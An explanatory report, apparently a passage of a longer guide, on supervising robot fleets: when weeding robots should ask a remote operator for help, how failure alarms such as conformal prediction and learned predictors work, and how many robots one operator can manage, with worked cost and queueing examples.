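In the invented weeding fleet, suppose a request costs $2, made up of $1 for two minutes of the operator's time and $1 for lost weeding. The robot could break a weeding tool and burst an irrigation line, causing $2,000 of damage. If the operator catches 95% of hazards, the robot should ask whenever it estimates that its chance of causing that damage is above 2 / (0.95 × 2,000), or about 1 in 950.

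If the operator catches only half of the hazards, the threshold rises to 0.2%, or one chance in 500. A less reliable operator makes each question less valuable, so the robot should ask fewer of them. But the robot can also avoid the object without asking and leave that patch for somebody to weed by hand. The formula leaves out this option, so the higher threshold doesn't mean the robot should drive on more often.

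If hand weeding costs $20, the robot should ask a reliable operator when *p*, the chance of harm, is between 0.1% and 18%, but an unreliable one only when it is between 0.2% and 1.8%. Above these ranges, avoiding the object is cheaper than asking, so the robot should skip more objects when the operator is unreliable.

The calculation assumes that the operator never rejects a harmless object. Each mistaken rejection sends the robot on an unnecessary detour, which makes asking less worthwhile and raises the threshold. Overloading the operator with reports may also lower *h*. The hardest number to obtain is *p*, because the robot has to estimate it from sensors that may be the source of the problem.

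The formula is also a poor guide when the possible harm is an injury to a person. If a farm valued a serious injury at $10 million, the threshold would be about one chance in five million, far too small for a camera system to estimate reliably. Many people would also object to weighing an injury against two minutes of work. A fixed rule that the robot stops whenever a person may be in its path avoids both problems.

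### Why most reports are false alarms

Even a good detector sends mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose a fleet drives past objects 100,000 times, and one pass in 1,000 involves a hazard. The robots detect 99% of the hazards and also report 2% of the harmless objects.

| | Real hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reports | 99 | 1,998 | 2,097 |
| Robot drives on | 1 | 97,902 | 97,903 |
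| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 reports, about 5%, are real. The operator sees about 20 false alarms for every real hazard reported, although the detector is right about 98% of the time. If the robots detected 99.9% of hazards, the share of real reports would still be about 5%, but reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 33%.

The proportion of reports that are real falls as a farm gets safer. If a farm clears its fields so well that only one pass in 10,000 involves a hazard, about 0.5% of reports will be real. The operator may wrongly conclude that the robots have become unreliable.

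A trigger can produce mostly false alarms without being too sensitive. At $2 each, the 2,097 reports cost about $4,200. If the operator catches 95% of the 99 real hazards among them, that prevents about $188,000 of damage. A report with a 5% chance of being real is far above the 0.1% threshold.

A farm deciding whether to increase the sensitivity should look at the additional reports separately. Suppose a more sensitive setting raises detection from 99% to 99.9% but raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 10%. The robots would send almost 8,000 more reports, and on average fewer than one of them would be real. The farm would spend about $16,000 to prevent about $1,700 of damage. It could miss this loss if it looked only at the total, because all the reports together would still save money.

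By this arithmetic, asking is worthwhile even if only one report in 900 is real. But the arithmetic also assumes that the operator checks the last report of the day as carefully as the first, and someone who has approved hundreds of harmless objects in a row may approve the next without really looking.

Berg reports that Monarch's tractor trial recorded 40,498 detections of humans in 590 hours of autonomous operation, or about one every 52 seconds, with no injuries. Cal/OSHA required the remote operator to check the video at every alert. If each detection had produced a separate alert, one tractor would have occupied that operator almost continuously. Berg does not explain how Monarch counted detections, and a single worker walking beside the tractor may account for many of them.

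If the detector worked properly, most of these detections were of real people, whom the tractor could handle by warning them, slowing down or stopping. A farm could record such events for later review and alert the operator only when the tractor has made an emergency stop or failed to react as it should. The records would still not show how many people the tractor missed, because they would list only the people it detected. Cal/OSHA had hoped to learn more about this by watching the tractor among workers, but when its staff visited in February 2022, the workers had left the test field.

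### Reporting while work continues

Some problems do not justify an immediate stop. Robotics 24/7 reports that Deere's system notifies the farmer of unusual changes in work quality, and that the farmer can adjust the tractor's speed and working depth remotely. Similarly, The Robot Report says the app for ecoRobotix's solar-powered weeding robot, the AVO, alerts the grower when there is a problem.

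These reports need a deadline for a response. Suppose one of the invented weeding robots passes 3,000 lettuces an hour and normally damages 0.5% of them. Its blade shifts slightly and the damage rises to 2%, or 45 extra lettuces an hour. The farm loses seven or eight extra lettuces if the operator reads the report within ten minutes, but 360 if it goes unread for eight hours. A sensible rule would let the robot continue for perhaps half an hour and then stop it if nobody has responded, or sooner if the damage increases quickly.

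A robot should count repeated small errors, because each one may look too minor to report. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from an underground robot competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The team's planning software sometimes chose a route that a robot could not drive. After the robot failed, the software still listed the route as unexplored and could send the robot back. This happened a few times during one event and wasted search time.

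The team proposed making the software remember the failed route and ignore it. A weeding robot that has failed three times to get past the same rut could do the same, then ask for help if no other route existed. Failures should be counted for each place as well as for each robot. If four robots each fail once at the same rut, none of them reaches a limit of three, even though the rut needs filling.

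### When the operator should act unasked

Ohradzansky and colleagues originally planned for very little human involvement with their robots. During the first competition event, their supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or the wrong locations. The team then gave the supervisor a way to correct the reports. It also added a joystick and a tool for sending a robot to a chosen point. Manual control was sometimes the only way to get a robot out of trouble.

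In Monarch's trial, Cal/OSHA required the remote operator to stop the tractor if it failed to brake for a person, and to check the video at least twice an hour even if no alert had arrived. After any failure of the required safety functions, the tractor had to stay out of use until someone had inspected it and made any necessary repairs.

Checking each robot twice an hour is useful for problems that develop slowly. A fault that begins at a random moment will continue for 15 minutes on average before the next check, which may be acceptable for a blade that is slightly out of place. A tractor heading towards a person would reach them long before then. If each check took 30 seconds, an operator with ten robots would also spend ten minutes of every hour on checks before answering any requests.

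Bystanders can report problems that neither the robot nor the operator has seen. Cal/OSHA required signs around Monarch's test fields with contact details for someone who could stop the tractor quickly. The signs had to be in English, Spanish and any other language the workers spoke. An operator who receives such a call should stop the robot before asking questions, because a needless stop wastes a few minutes, while a delay could lead to someone losing a leg. Each robot should also carry a large number so that callers can identify it.

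According to Tesla's reply to Markey, riders in its driverless taxis can request help and speak to remote staff. The company's software assigns each connection, so staff cannot connect to a car whenever they choose. This limits unnecessary interference, but it also prevents them from checking a car that seems to be behaving oddly and has sent no request. A weeding robot has no passenger to report a problem, so its operator needs to be able to open its video at any time.

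An operator should also act when a robot stops sending its regular status signal, such as a position report every few seconds. Its radio may have failed while it continues to work safely, or it may have overturned in a ditch. The operator cannot tell which, and a remote stop command may not get through, so they should try the command and also send somebody to the robot's last known position.

When several robots develop the same fault, the operator should consider stopping the whole fleet. If each of the ten invented robots independently had a camera fault on one working day in 100, two or more would have faults on the same day only about once in 230 working days. If two cameras fail within an hour, a common cause such as dust, condensation or a faulty software update is therefore much more likely than coincidence, and the remaining robots may have the same problem undetected.

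Robots that share information can also spread errors. Ohradzansky and colleagues' robots combined their maps, and during one event a robot that had misjudged its starting position could have placed a false wall across another robot's corridor. The team had already programmed each robot to give its own measurements priority over a neighbour's, so the second robot could continue. Without that safeguard, the supervisor would have seen a healthy robot fail to enter an empty corridor because of another robot's error.

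An operator may hesitate to halt a whole fleet over two broken cameras, particularly if a manager will later ask about the lost work. Cal/OSHA required Monarch to name two coordinators with authority to stop use of its test tractors immediately. A farm can give its operator the same authority in writing and specify how many matching faults should prompt a halt.

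## How does a robot recognise that it needs help?

A robot can easily detect that its bumper has touched something, but it is much harder for it to detect that its software's classification is unreliable, for example that an object classified as a clod of earth may be a fawn. Engineers use four main methods, often in combination.

| Method | Input | Calculation | Output | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
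| Fixed limits and sensor checks | Readings such as tilt, speed and position | Compare each reading with a limit, or with another reading | Yes or no | Problems that no sensor measures or nobody foresaw |
| Model disagreement | One scene, processed by several trained models | Measure how far apart their answers are | A disagreement score | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Failure predictor | Current images and motion | Compare them with patterns learned from past trouble | A score for trouble ahead | Kinds of trouble missing from the past records |
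| Conformal prediction | Scores from a model, with past cases whose outcome is known | Rank the past scores and pick one as the threshold | A threshold with a known average error rate | Conditions unlike those of the past cases |

### Fixed limits and sensor checks

Some triggers, such as a tilt trigger, compare a sensor reading with a fixed limit chosen by an engineer, while a sensor check compares readings with one another. If the wheels are turning at half a metre per second but the satellite position has not changed for ten seconds, the wheels are probably spinning in mud, although each reading looks normal by itself. A camera image that stays exactly the same for several seconds suggests that the camera has frozen.

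An inspector can test a tilt limit by tilting the robot, which is a great advantage over the other methods. However, somebody has to anticipate each problem and fit a sensor that measures it. Limits and sensor checks also do not help when the sensors work but the software misidentifies what they detect.

A limit can also trigger help too late. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 robots that shared far fewer human helpers. In one arrangement, a robot got help only after a failure it could not recover from, such as falling over. Their method also sent help to robots whose software was uncertain or whose predicted risk of failure was high. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human time as the arrangements they compared it with. The robots also learned from the help, so earlier warnings may explain only part of the gain.

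### Disagreement among several models

Developers can train several models on different random samples of the same examples. The models give similar answers in familiar situations but often differ in unfamiliar ones, which their training covered less well. If three models propose steering angles of 1, 2 and 3 degrees, the variance is about 0.7. If they propose −10, 2 and 14 degrees, the average is still 2 degrees but the variance is 96, so the robot should ask the operator for help.

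*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used this variance, a measure from earlier research, to decide when a robot should hand control to a person. The person chooses how often the robot may ask for help, for example in 1% of time steps, and the software sets the variance threshold at the level that only 1% of earlier time steps exceeded. This makes the workload easier to plan, but the threshold then reflects the person's available time rather than the danger.

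A robot's models can agree on what to do at a step where it could still easily fail. A weeding robot may have turned beside the same ditch hundreds of times, so the scene is familiar and the models agree, but a small steering error would still tip it in. ThriftyDAgger therefore adds a model that estimates the robot's chance of failing the task from its current position. The robot asks for help if either the disagreement between models or the estimated risk is too high.

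In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts when it could ask for help. With help, a version trained and run without the disagreement score succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, and one without the risk estimate succeeded in 18. Twenty attempts is a small sample, and 20 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

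Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots each. When the robots requested help using ThriftyDAgger, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks, even though the participants played a memory game between requests. When participants watched all three robots and decided when to step in, the average was 5.1. Letting the robots request help worked better than continuous watching, at least for indoor arms, where a failed attempt does little harm.

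Outdoors, unfamiliar ground is often harmless. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025), a paper on off-road robots, warns that methods based on unfamiliarity can reject ground that is new to the robot but safe to cross. For example, a weeding robot trained on bare soil might ask for help along the entire length of a field newly covered with straw.

### Failure predictors trained on past interventions

Each time an operator takes over, the robot logs an example of trouble. A failure predictor learns from these examples and from uneventful driving to estimate whether similar trouble is coming. Some predictors also learn from recorded failures, but field robots produce few of these because an operator usually steps in before the robot fails.

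The moment an operator takes over is a poor label for when a robot needs help, because people watch a situation develop before they act. In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) instead had three people watch recordings from a small off-road robot with a forward-facing camera. Each person marked the earliest moment at which continuing along the robot's path would have led into a hazard. Using the median of the three times as the label, Kang and Seo trained a model to estimate the chance that such a moment would arrive within the next four seconds. The model uses the camera image, the planned path, its curvature and the robot's speed.

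The model was trained on 163 takeovers and 329 minutes of normal driving at six sites, then tested on 142 takeovers at five other sites. It detected 85 of them. An otherwise identical model that learned from the takeover times detected only 34. The second model produced a few extremely high scores during normal driving, which used up most of the false alarms the test allowed.

The alarm also depends on how the robot combines successive scores. Kang and Seo rescale each score so that a typical moment of normal driving is 0, then keep a running total, *C*:

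new *C* = the larger of 0 and (old *C* + score − 3)

Suppose the alarm sounds when *C* reaches 7. A single score of 8, perhaps from a flash of sunlight, raises *C* to 5, and two normal readings bring it back to 0. A steady score of 5 adds 2 each time, so *C* reaches 8 after four readings, or two seconds at this robot's rate. When the researchers applied a threshold to each score separately, the same model detected 53 takeovers instead of 85. The running total delays the alarm while evidence builds up, so it suits gradual hazards, such as a slowly worsening slope, better than sudden ones, such as a person stepping out from behind a tree.

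A predictor can only learn from what its records contain. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) describes simulated drives with noisy sensors, drifting controls and weakened obstacle avoidance. About 2% of the recorded moments were near misses, but there were no collisions, so a predictor trained on this data has no examples of what comes before one. If a farm robot damages lettuces and the operator doesn't notice, the log records that hour as normal driving, and the predictor learns to treat the damage as normal.

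One remedy is to combine a predictor with a test for unfamiliar conditions. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) does this for a robot that reads industrial gauges. The predictor recognises known kinds of misreading, so the operator knows what to correct, and the test covers failures that were absent from training.

### Conformal prediction: a threshold from past errors

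The scores from these methods are hard to interpret on their own, because a model that gives its answers a probability of 90% may be right much less often than that. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that checks how the model performed on past cases with known answers, instead of relying on the stated probability.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that use a language model to plan their actions. Its system, KnowNo, keeps every plausible action and asks a person to choose if more than one remains.

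Suppose the weeding robot can drive on, go round an object or wait for someone to come. The farm collects 199 past situations that the developers did not use for training, and an expert labels the correct action in each. These are the calibration examples. For each one, the farm calculates an error score:

error score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the correct action

If the model gave the correct action a probability of 0.9, the error score is 0.1. The farm then sorts the 199 scores from smallest to largest. For *N* examples and a permitted error rate *ε*, the threshold is the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up if necessary. With 199 examples and a 5% error rate, the position is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

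Suppose the 190th score is 0.85. An action is plausible if the model gives it a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15. At one object, the model gives 0.70 to going round, 0.25 to driving on and 0.05 to waiting. Two actions are plausible, so the robot asks for help. At the next object, the probabilities are 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. Only going round is plausible, so the robot does it without asking.

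If the new situation comes from the same conditions as the 199 old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Setting the threshold at the 190th-lowest old score therefore gives a 190 in 200 chance, or 95%, that the new score is no higher than the threshold and the correct action is still on the list.

This argument works even if the model is poor. A poor model has higher error scores, which raise the threshold and leave more actions on the list, so the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, Ren and colleagues found that the robot asked 67% of the time with one language model and 86% with another. With both, 87% of the final plans were correct.

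### What the 95% means

The guarantee is that the correct action will be on the list in at least 95% of similar situations, on average. A robot acting alone may be right less often than that. In 1,000 situations, for example, the correct action may be missing from the list 50 times. If the robot acts alone in 600 of the 1,000 situations, and those 600 include all 50 errors, it is wrong about 8% of the time when it acts alone.

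The average can also hide dangerously poor performance at the field's edges, where people and animals are most likely to enter. If 90% of situations occur in open rows and 10% at the edges, the list could contain the correct action 99% of the time in the rows but only 59% of the time at the edges, and the overall figure would still be 95%.

The true figure also depends on which calibration examples happen to be drawn. With 199 examples, it falls between roughly 92% and 97% for about nine in ten sets. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold so that their target would hold for 99% of possible sets.

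Their guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. If people had answered 5% of its questions wrongly, up to about three more tasks per hundred would have failed. The taxi in Austin asked for help, but the agent gave it the wrong answer.

Many failure alarms use conformal prediction differently, setting the threshold from the highest score in each of a number of successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states that this guarantees the share of successful runs with a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. There is no such guarantee for the share of failures that the alarm misses. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduces an alarm called FIPER, explains that a guarantee about failures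 would require examples of failures. A farm that reads "95% guaranteed" in a brochure therefore needs to know which kind of error the figure covers.

It should also ask how long a run is. Suppose each of the ten invented weeding robots completes 90 crop rows a day and a run is one row. A 5% limit allows 45 false alarms a day across the fleet. If a run is a whole day's work, the same limit allows one false alarm across the fleet every two days.

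A 5% limit needs at least 19 successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 for each task, so its threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, and one unusual run can move it a long way. Some developers leave out the "+ 1" in the formula. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this, so it describes its error level as approximate. The omission matters little with 199 runs but more with 20.

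### Why a new field or season can void the guarantee

The rank argument fails if the new situations differ systematically from the old ones. A farm might collect its 199 examples in May, when the soil is dry and the seedlings are small. By October the plants are taller, the sun is lower and leaves cover the soil. If 40 of the next 200 situations have error scores above the May threshold, the correct action is missing from the list 20% of the time instead of 5%. The robot's software could not detect this, because it can calculate an error score only when somebody supplies the correct answer.

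In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested failure alarms on a real robot arm with clutter, different lighting and unfamiliar objects. They compared an existing alarm with one trained and calibrated partly on deliberately varied scenes. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The varied scenes raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81 with one control program and from 0.41 to 0.54 with another.

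A rule that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.77 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. With the second program, both alarms did worse on this measure than that rule. Constant alarms score well here because more than half of the runs ended in failure, but they would be useless on a farm where nearly all runs succeed. Varied scenes improved the alarm but did not make it reliable in new conditions.

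Recalibrating in each field takes little effort if it requires only normal driving. Kang and Seo reset their alarm threshold using the first two minutes at each new site, aiming for ten false alarms an hour, and got between 7.3 and 12.9. This controls the false alarm rate, but two minutes of uneventful driving doesn't show whether the alarm will still detect hazards.

Recalibrating a system like KnowNo also requires correct answers. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 examples for tasks with a single decision, and a farm could spend that long at the start of each season. Few, if any, of the farm's examples would involve a person or a fawn.

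### How well the alarms work

The *CUSP* test is the closest of these to a working field robot. Kang and Seo's alarm detected 85 of the 142 takeovers with a target of ten false alarms an hour, while the best of nine other methods detected 26 with the same target. At two of the sites, the robot was driving itself, and the alarm detected 44 of 61 takeovers. At the other three, a person was driving, and the researchers reconstructed the planned path from where the robot went afterwards. A real alarm would not have that information, so the result from the first two sites is more realistic.

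The ground was also unusually difficult, with one takeover for every minute and a half of normal driving. The alarm detected 85 hazards and raised about 32 false alarms, so most of its alarms were real. Hazards are much rarer on a flat vegetable field, so most alarms there would be false.

At this setting, an operator supervising ten robots would receive 100 false alarms an hour, which would take 200 minutes to answer at two minutes each. Reducing the rate to three an hour per robot would still fill the operator's whole hour. At the three sites with a human driver, it would also have cut the share of takeovers detected from about half to roughly 15%. In its present form, the alarm is more useful for making a robot slow down than for calling a person.

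The warning times support this. Of the 85 alarms, 64 came more than two seconds before the person took over. Two seconds is enough time for a slow robot to brake but not for a person to respond, so the robot would have to stop first and then ask for help. Kang and Seo tested only the alarm, not how the robot should respond to it.

Tests on robot arms have produced more results, but their tasks are short and have a clear end, and researchers can repeat failures at will. FIPER raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the control program's next movements are also uncertain. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but misses more failures. ThriftyDAgger requests help if either signal is high.

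*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tests FIPER, a method that raises an alarm when it predicts that a robot will fail. The paper measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. FIPER scored 85% when a real arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and 66% when a simulated arm sorted blocks. In the rope task, it flagged the failures about a third of the way through the run.

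*SAFE* (2025) describes another alarm, which learns from the internal signals of the robot's control program during successful and failed runs. In simulation, it gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 81% of the time on tasks from its training and 77% to 78% of the time on new tasks. The drop is moderate, but the new tasks involved the same kinds of arm doing similar work.

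*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can achieve an excellent warning time by raising an alarm immediately on every run, so an early alarm is not necessarily a good one. In FIPER's chair-pushing test, one comparison method flagged failures at the very start but had a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance.

Robots can also recover from some failures without help. *FailureSpot* (2026) marks when each failure begins and, if the robot recovers and finishes the task, when it recovers. *RESCUE* (2026) recommends judging an alarm together with the intervention it triggers. On a farm, the useful measure would be how many plants and tools the alarm saved and how many injuries it prevented, weighed against the work lost to unnecessary stops.

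### The robot that is confident and wrong

The weeding robot's software could give the fawn a 98% probability of being a clod of earth while the robot's readings stay within their limits. If the training pictures contained no fawns, several models trained on them would probably all classify it as a clod. Driving on would then be the only action left on the conformal list, so the robot would not ask for help, an error that the 5% error rate permits.

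The probabilities that robots' control programs give to their own actions can be almost useless for warning of failure. *SAFE* compared several ways of using them to tell failed runs from successful ones in simulation. On average, these methods ranked a failed run as more doubtful than a successful one 48% to 62% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't always help either. Ren and colleagues put some questions to a language model 20 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt. In some situations, none of the 20 answers was the correct action, so they didn't indicate what the model had missed.

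A separate monitor can catch some of these errors if it learns from different evidence. The *CUSP* alarm was trained on people's judgements about danger, while the robot's navigation software was trained to choose a path. Other methods also raised alarms when bushes blocked the way, but they detected very little when the path ahead looked clear and the ground sloped sideways. *CUSP* detected 85 of the 142 takeovers, while FIPER's combination of unfamiliarity and uncertainty, adapted to this robot, detected 21. This is good evidence for a separate monitor, although *CUSP* still missed 57 takeovers. It also uses the same low camera as the navigation software, so neither can detect a ditch hidden behind a rise.

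A second sensor can detect things the camera misses. A thermal camera might distinguish a fawn from a clod of earth on a cool morning, though less well after the sun has warmed the soil. Suppose the ordinary camera misses one animal in 100 and the thermal camera misses one in 20. If their misses are unrelated, both cameras will miss one animal in 2,000. If half of the ordinary camera's misses happen because tall weeds hide the animal from both cameras, both will miss about one in 190.

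These experiments did not measure how many confident mistakes a second sensor prevents in operation. *CUSP* offers indirect support. It used a tilt sensor during training to give more weight to hazards that had visibly tipped the robot, which raised the number of detected takeovers from 45 to 85. The alarm does not use the tilt sensor while the robot is driving.

Having a person check a random sample of the robot's pictures can reveal mistakes the robot did not report. Suppose the invented fleet passes 5,000 objects a day without asking and misidentifies one in 1,000. An operator who checks 100 of the pictures at random each day will find a mistake about once every ten days, usually after the robot has driven on, so review is mainly useful for measuring the error rate. If the operator has checked 3,000 pictures and found no mistakes, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Reviewers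 should judge each picture before seeing the robot's answer, which may influence what they notice. Studies of failure alarms rarely test this kind of review, so its value on a working farm can only be estimated from calculations like these.

A fixed height limit may protect the fawn best. If a laser scanner measures anything taller than 10 centimetres between the rows, the robot could treat it as an unidentified object, however the camera software classifies it. The robot would then also avoid many real clods.

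## How many robots can one person supervise?

A weeding robot that goes around every doubtful object without asking leaves its operator free to help other robots. The fan-out formula uses neglect time and interaction time to estimate how many robots one person can supervise, but it gives an upper limit that a real operator is unlikely to reach. Trials have put one person in charge of between 1 and 174 robots, but the operator's job differed so much between trials that their results are hard to compare.

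### The fan-out formula

In the invented weeding fleet, each robot works for 30 minutes and then needs the operator for 2. While one robot works, the operator has time to help 30 / 2 = 15 others, one after another. Counting the first robot as well gives 16:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 30 / 2 + 1 = 16

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, attribute this formula to a researcher named Olsen. It is equivalent to dividing the length of a robot's whole cycle by the length of the part that needs a person. Each robot takes up 2 minutes in every 32, or one-sixteenth of the operator's time.

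One operator could serve 16 robots without delay only if the robots stopped exactly two minutes apart all day. Real robots stop whenever they run into a problem, so two may stop in the same minute. One of them then has to wait, even if the operator was idle just before. The formula also leaves the operator no time for a break.

Whetten and colleagues spell out another assumption, that the operator turns to each robot at the moment its performance falls to the lowest acceptable level and leaves as soon as performance is good enough again. They call this a severe limitation because real operators get distracted or stay with a robot a little longer to be safe.

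The formula has no separate term for the time an operator needs to switch between robots, so a farm that timed its two-minute requests with an operator who had only one robot would leave that time out. If switching adds a minute to each request, the fan-out is 30 / 3 + 1 = 11. Routine checks of 30 seconds per robot twice an hour, on top of the original two-minute requests, would lower the upper limit from 16 robots to about 12.

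Neglect time also depends on how good the work has to be. Suppose a robot's blade slips gradually, and the robot damages 1% of lettuces after 30 minutes without attention and 2% after 60 minutes. With the same robot and operator, a farm that tolerates 1% damage has a neglect time of 30 minutes and a fan-out of 16, while a farm that tolerates 2% has a neglect time of 60 minutes and a fan-out of 31. A manufacturer's fan-out figure therefore means little unless the manufacturer also states the standard of work it assumes.

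### How long the robots wait

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard model for one repairer looking after a fixed number of machines. Here the operator is the repairer and the robots are the machines. A working robot stops and requests help every 30 minutes on average, and is equally likely to stop at any moment. The operator handles requests in the order they arrive. Each request takes 2 minutes on average, but many are shorter and a few are much longer.

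Let *N* be the number of robots and *n* the number that have stopped, including the one the operator is helping. The other *N* − *n* robots are working, so new requests arrive at a rate of (*N* − *n*) / 30 a minute. The operator finishes requests at a rate of 1/2 a minute. Over a long period, the number of stopped robots must rise from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back again, which gives

chance of *n* + 1 stopped / chance of *n* stopped = (*N* − *n*) / 15

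With eight robots, having none stopped is given a weight of 1. Having one stopped then has a weight of 8/15, or 0.533, having two stopped has a weight of 0.533 × 7/15, or 0.249, and so on up to eight. The nine weights add up to 1.926. The chance that no robot needs help is 1 / 1.926, or 52%, so the operator is busy the other 48% of the time.

In a 600-minute day, 48% is about 288 minutes, enough for 144 two-minute requests, or 18 per robot. Each robot therefore sends a request about every 33.3 minutes. It works for 30 of those minutes and gets the operator's attention for 2, so it waits for about 1.3 minutes.

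The same calculation for other fleet sizes gives:

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests in 10 hours | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.4 minutes | 74 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 48% | 1.3 minutes | 144 | 7.2 |
| 12 | 69% | 2.8 minutes | 207 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 86% | 5.4 minutes | 257 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 95% | 9.9 minutes | 286 | 14.3 |

Going from 8 robots to 16 raises the number of requests by 78% and makes the average wait about four times as long. With 16 robots, several are sometimes waiting at once, but the operator still has nothing to do for 14% of the day, when all the robots are working.

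One operator can keep at most 15 of these robots working, however many the farm buys. An operator who was busy all day would answer 300 requests, and each answer lets a robot work for 30 minutes, so the total is equivalent to 15 robots working for ten hours. The eighth robot adds 0.85 of a robot's work to the fleet, the sixteenth about half, and the twentieth about a quarter.

The cheapest fleet size depends on what robots and operators cost. If an operator costs $300 a day and each robot $100, the cheapest fleet is 12 or 13 robots, at about $145 for each full day of robot work. With 16 robots the farm pays $148 because more of them stand idle, and with 8 it pays $153 because the operator's wages are spread over fewer robots. Choosing 8 robots over 12 raises the cost of the work by about 5% but cuts the average wait by more than half.

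The average wait does not show how often a robot waits too long. If a stopped robot starts to cause trouble after 7 minutes, for instance by blocking a farm track, the operator will be too late for about 4% of requests with 8 robots and about 31% with 16.

Switching time has a larger effect in this model than in the simple formula, because every extra minute spent on one robot also delays the robots waiting behind it. If requests take 3 minutes instead of 2, the average wait rises from 1.3 to 3.3 minutes with 8 robots, and from 5.4 to 16 minutes with 16 robots.

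The model is still optimistic in treating requests as independent, since a dust cloud can stop several robots at once, and in assuming that the operator works equally fast and well all day. It is slightly pessimistic in another way, because waits would be shorter if every request took exactly two minutes.

*How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) describes versions of fan-out from 2007 and 2008 that add three kinds of waiting. A robot may wait while the operator helps another one, while the operator decides what to do, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and not noticed that it needs help. A version from 2014 adds the time available before a robot's problem leads to damage. This is probably the most useful addition for a farm, because a robot can stand for an hour in a quiet row but not on a track.

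### Two robots in rough country

*The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* (Scholtz, 2004), a study published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied this kind of reasoning to semi-autonomous vehicles driving off-road. It used data from a test of the technology's readiness, which measured how long the operator needed to understand the vehicle's situation before each type of intervention and how long the intervention then took. Scholtz concluded that one operator could feasibly control two such vehicles in both arid and wooded terrain. An operator could also control one vehicle while doing another task, but would then need a way to keep track of what the vehicle was doing.

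Two is a low figure, and the technology is more than 20 years old, but difficult ground can still produce a similar result. In Kang and Seo's test of a small off-road robot, people took over about once every 1.5 minutes of normal driving. If each takeover occupied an operator for two minutes, the fan-out would be 1.5 / 2 + 1, or 1.75 robots. The same robot might need help far less often on a flat field, so a ratio measured on one kind of ground is a poor guide to the ratio on another.

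### The same operators, different tasks

In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) tested experienced military operators in a simulated control room. They varied the operators' task and screens between trials, so their results can help explain why published ratios differ.

| Operator's task | Machines | Operators tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
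| Check each drone's readings against a paper list | 5 drones | 5 | Checking one drone took 5 minutes, and the work was exhausting within an hour |
| Check readings with automatic warnings and one map icon per drone | Up to 20 drones | 5 | Coped with 15 to 17 |
| The same, with graphs for tracing the cause of a fault | Up to 20 drones | 5 | Coped with up to 10 |
| Guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline | 3 drones | 10 | Seven gave up before the end |
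| Watch cameras for obstacles and hazards along a fence | 5 ground robots | 3 | Missed 4% of obstacles and 3% of hazards |
| Drive along the fence and watch for hazards | 1 ground robot | 3 | Missed 6% of obstacles and 5% of hazards |

Porat and colleagues conclude that one experienced operator can monitor the condition of up to 15 drones but can control the missions of no more than three. When monitoring 15, the operator watches an icon for each drone to check that its engines, communications and other systems are in order, and does not look at what its cameras show.

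The graphs improved operators' work but reduced the number of drones each could handle. Operators had taken 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault, and with the graphs they took under 5 minutes in 95% of cases. But they then spent more of their time investigating faults, which left less for the other drones. A farm that gives its operator better diagnostic tools may also find that the operator can supervise fewer robots, even if the tools work well.

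The fence trials are closer to farm work. The ground robots moved at 7 km/h, and about 100 events occurred in an hour. When one person drove the robot and another watched the fence, the observer took 3 seconds on average to identify a hazard. One person doing both jobs took 9 seconds. Someone who only watched took 4.5 seconds, even with cameras from five robots. The small differences in missed hazards prove little because there were only three participants, but the tripled reaction time fits the operators' difficulty in switching between driving and looking. An operator who sometimes has to drive a weeding robot remotely should therefore hand the other robots to somebody else before driving.

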